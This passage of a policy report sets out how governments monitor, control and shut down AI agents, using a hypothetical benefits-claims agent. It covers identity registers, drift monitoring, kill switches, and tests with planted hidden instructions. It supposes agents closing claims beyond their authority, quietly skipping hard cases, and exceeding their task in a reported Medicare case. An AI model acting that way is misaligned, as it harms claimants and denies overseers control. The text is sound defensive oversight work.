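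A log can still mislead if it records the wrong name. When version C used a copy of a clerk's account, the log would have shown the clerk stopping the payment. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which may be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording on whose behalf the agent acts. A user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the user has.

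IMDA acknowledges that this is partly unsolved. Access systems typically give each account a fixed set of permissions and assume that one person uses it. Version C might work for 12 clerks, only some of whom are allowed to see medical files. If it has one account with all their permissions combined, a junior clerk could use it to get a file they aren't allowed to open. Agents that create further agents make this worse, because each new agent needs its own identity and limits.

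Digital NSW suggests that agencies add each AI agent to their asset register and schedule reviews. The cyber agencies go further and recommend that systems refuse any unregistered agent. They also recommend that staff periodically compare the register with the agents actually running. If the register lists 12 agents and staff find 15, three have bypassed approval, perhaps because a supplier added them to software the agency already had.

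Identities and registers together partly restore the assumption that one body is responsible, because they link an action to an agent and the agent to its named owner. They don't identify an outside agent like the one in the Medicare portal. And if someone steals an agent's key, the log will show the thief's actions as the agent's.

### Triggers for reassessment

An agent's version may not stay fixed, so the guidance lists changes that should reopen the assessment. The Government of Canada's list covers changes to an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope, and to the relevant law or policy. It omits a new model and an edited prompt, either of which could easily affect version C without anyone noticing, although the guide does tell staff to watch for declining quality when configurations change.

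Digital NSW covers both. It makes the owner responsible for monitoring changes to models, prompts, logic and components, and asks agencies to re-approve changes to tools, data and connectors. An agency could combine the two lists, but it should also add the harness, the Australian Signals Directorate's term for the software around a model that handles planning and tool use. This is because an update to the harness can change what an agent does even when the model stays the same.

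Neither list specifies how big a change has to be to count, or what test the agent must pass afterwards. Change control plans for medical devices specify both in advance, and an agency could write a similar plan for version C. The agency also has to know about the change. IMDA suggests setting out suppliers' obligations in the contract and, where gaps remain, reconsidering whether the risk is tolerable.

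### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring has to catch harm that agents can cause within their limits and changes that nobody reported. Under the Australian addendum, agencies must monitor agents continuously. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests checking whether an agent drifts from its goals or acts outside its permissions, and tracking the sequence of its actions, which might reveal the email about a claimant's illness. It also recommends a "control tower", a central system where staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose.

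IMDA describes three ways to raise an alert: fixed thresholds, such as a limit on repeated calls to one tool; statistical methods that detect unusual behaviour; and agents that monitor other agents. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may halt the agent until a person has reviewed the alert.

At 160 claims a day and 12 steps per claim, version C takes about 1,920 actions a day. Suppose 1% of them are wrong, and the monitor catches half of those but also flags 1% of the correct actions. Staff would get about 29 alerts a day, 19 of them false, and the monitor would miss nearly ten wrong actions. One or two people could handle the alerts, but only if they keep taking them seriously when two out of three are false.

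The clerks who approve an agent's payment changes need monitoring as well. According to Baker McKenzie, Singapore's updated framework suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Clerks who approve every change in four seconds probably aren't reading what they approve.

### One design for continuous assurance

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* sets out a scheme for agents that office staff build themselves. It was prompted by an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Someone asked how anyone would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, and nobody could answer. Applied to version C, the scheme has five steps:

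1. Dependency map. The owner registers the agent, its task and its importance, with some examples of good results. The agency then lists everything the agent relies on, including the model, prompt, document store, tools, permissions and schedules, and every system that uses its output.
2. Readiness conditions. The agency turns the map into minimum conditions that software can check. For instance, the document store returns this year's benefit rate, the tool for requesting payslips responds with the right fields, and the agent has an owner who still works there.
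3. Scheduled checks. Software tests these conditions at set times and after relevant changes, such as a new model or a changed permission.
4. Diagnosis. Each check produces a record with the type of failure, its severity, the strength of the evidence and a suggested fix. If nobody can verify a condition, the record shows "unknown" instead of a pass.
5. Escalation. For an unimportant agent, only the owner hears about a failure. For version C, an administrator would too, and could restrict the agent until it meets the conditions again.

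The researchers have tested only a prototype, a customised chatbot that reads a description of an agent and any evidence people supply. It doesn't run on a schedule unless someone connects it to one. The researchers wrote six scenarios, such as a missing source document and an agent with no owner, and decided the right finding for each beforehand. The prototype got all six right, but that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% even if the cases had been chosen at random, and the researchers chose them themselves. They didn't measure how many real failures the scheme would catch, how many false alarms it would raise or how quickly an agency would recover. Their auditor is also a language model, so it can drift in the same ways as the agents it checks.

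*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* proposes a design for larger organisations. It breaks each rule into claims and links them to evidence from monitoring tools. It then turns the evidence into passes and fails, and combines these into a result for a system or a whole organisation. A department with 200 agents could quickly see where a control had failed. But the result doesn't show how narrowly a system passed. If the pass mark is an error rate below 2%, version C's error rate could rise from 0.5% to 1.9% without changing its result. The researchers compared 13 existing frameworks and found that they rely on documents and lack the necessary automation. Their own design did well on the same benchmark, but they had devised it themselves.

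### Pause, shutdown and retirement

Someone has to be able to stop an agent that acts by itself. The Government of Canada calls for a "kill switch" external to the agent. For example, cutting off version C's account would work even if version C ignored a message telling it to stop. The cyber agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

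A sudden stop can cause errors too. If version C is stopped after it enters a new start date but before it recalculates the payment, the date and the amount on the file won't match. The agency needs safe stopping points, or software that undoes the changes to a half-finished claim.

It also needs people to take over the work. Stopping version C would send 160 claims a day back to clerks. At half an hour each, that is 80 hours, or about 11 full-time clerks. An agency that has moved those clerks to other jobs will hesitate to use the switch, and the remaining staff may have forgotten how to process a claim. Singapore's updated framework also warns about this loss of skill. A full-day rehearsal of manual takeover would reveal these problems, but a ten-minute one probably would not.

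Retirement matters because an unused agent may still have a working key. Canadian departments should remove the agent's access and archive the records they need to keep. The Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to shut down the agent's processes, decommission its memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. Deleting the logs could destroy evidence that a claimant needs for an appeal, so an agency should archive them first. It should also be careful about passing version C's memory to a successor, because the successor might inherit version C's mistakes.

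### What is binding

The Australian addendum is less binding than its use of "must" suggests. Agencies are expected to apply it, but it describes itself as best practice guidance. In the technical standard that it extends, agencies have to satisfy the required criteria "to meet the standard", according to the Digital Transformation Agency, but the explanatory notes under each criterion are generally not mandatory. Kill switches and automatic rollback appear in a list under a required criterion on fail-safes, so an agency could arguably meet that criterion in other ways.

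A separate policy imposes a firmer duty. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, federal agencies must finish an impact assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before they deploy any AI use that the policy covers. They have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses. Early experiments are exempt if they do not commit the agency to anything or put anyone at risk.

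Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The United States has an initiative to develop standards for agents, but the initiative itself doesn't require government agencies to do anything. Their main duties still come from Vought's 2025 memorandum, which covers AI agents but wasn't written for them.

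| Text | Whom it binds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales guidance, 2025 | Nobody, though other state policies still apply | Suggested: senior approval, an updated risk assessment, a tested takeover and rollback |
| Singapore's framework, 2026 | Nobody | Suggested: tests of whole workflows, logs, audits of human approvals |
| Cyber agencies' guidance, 2026 | Nobody | Suggested: simulated attacks, logs of tool use and changes to permissions |
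| Canada's guide, 2026 | Nobody by itself, but the Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds departments where it applies | Required by the Directive: a published impact assessment. Suggested by the guide: logs, audits, spot checks |
| Australian addendum, 2026 | Agencies that want to meet the technical standard | Required for that: tests of agents, tools and memory, and continuous monitoring |
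| Australian policy on AI use | Federal agencies, for the uses it covers | Required: an impact assessment before deployment |
| US memorandum, 2025 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Required: tests, an impact assessment, monitoring |

The Australian addendum comes closest to requiring proof that the limits work, because its testing criteria include checking that agents stay within their constraints and access controls. Under the other texts, an agency could probably meet its binding duties without testing whether version C can be made to exceed its limits, though an officer can still ask for that test before signing.

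### Evidence from inside the supplier

None of these controls shows how a provider trained its model or how often its agents have misbehaved elsewhere. Some AI companies now let outside assessors work inside them. With enough access, these assessors could check whether a dated release stays the same, read the results of failed tests, and find out how long the company takes to notice that an agent has gone beyond its task. In the Medicare case, this apparently took several weeks.

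Before relying on an assessor's report, an agency should find out who decided what the assessor could examine and whether the company could remove anything before publication. The company grants the access, so it may be able to end it. An assessor who studies whether a model could cause a catastrophe has little reason to test whether it handles housing benefit questions correctly. The findings describe the model on a particular date, whereas version C includes instructions, tools and records that the assessor has never seen. The report could therefore support the part of the approval that concerns the provider, but the agency would still have to test the assembled system. Australia's planned AI safety regulator may eventually make such evidence less dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation.

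### Version C with all the controls

Suppose the agency had applied every control before the claimant went into hospital. Version C has its own account, which can't close claims or stop payments. The provider's new model still treats three weeks of silence as a withdrawal, so the agent tries to close the claim. The software blocks the attempt and alerts a clerk, who phones the claimant's family, and the landlord gets the rent. The same limit would have worked if the cause had been a mistake with permissions, because the agency would have found the copied account when it tested what version C could do.

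Other mistakes would remain. Version C could leave difficult claims untouched without breaching its permissions, though the agency could add an alert for any claim with no activity for ten days. It could enter a plausible but wrong date, or send a claimant a letter that misstates the law. It could also ask people from one district for more documents than everyone else, even if its permissions allowed each request.

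No government appears to have measured how much these controls reduce harm. The Government of Canada suggests useful measures, such as the time taken to pause an agent, the time taken to fix a problem and the number of cases affected, but reports no results. The closest thing to evidence is Singapore's collection of case studies. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. Rajah & Tann report that this limited the possible damage and gave GovTech time to build central logging and test its safeguards against attacks. This is encouraging, but it is a single rollout with nothing to compare it with.

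An agency could measure the effect of the limits itself by running version C twice on a copy of its records, once with the limits on and once with them off. The copy would include 200 planted problems, such as letters containing hidden instructions. Staff would then count the wrong changes that reached the records and the hours that passed before anyone noticed them. If several agencies ran the same test, they could also compare results to see which controls were worth their cost.
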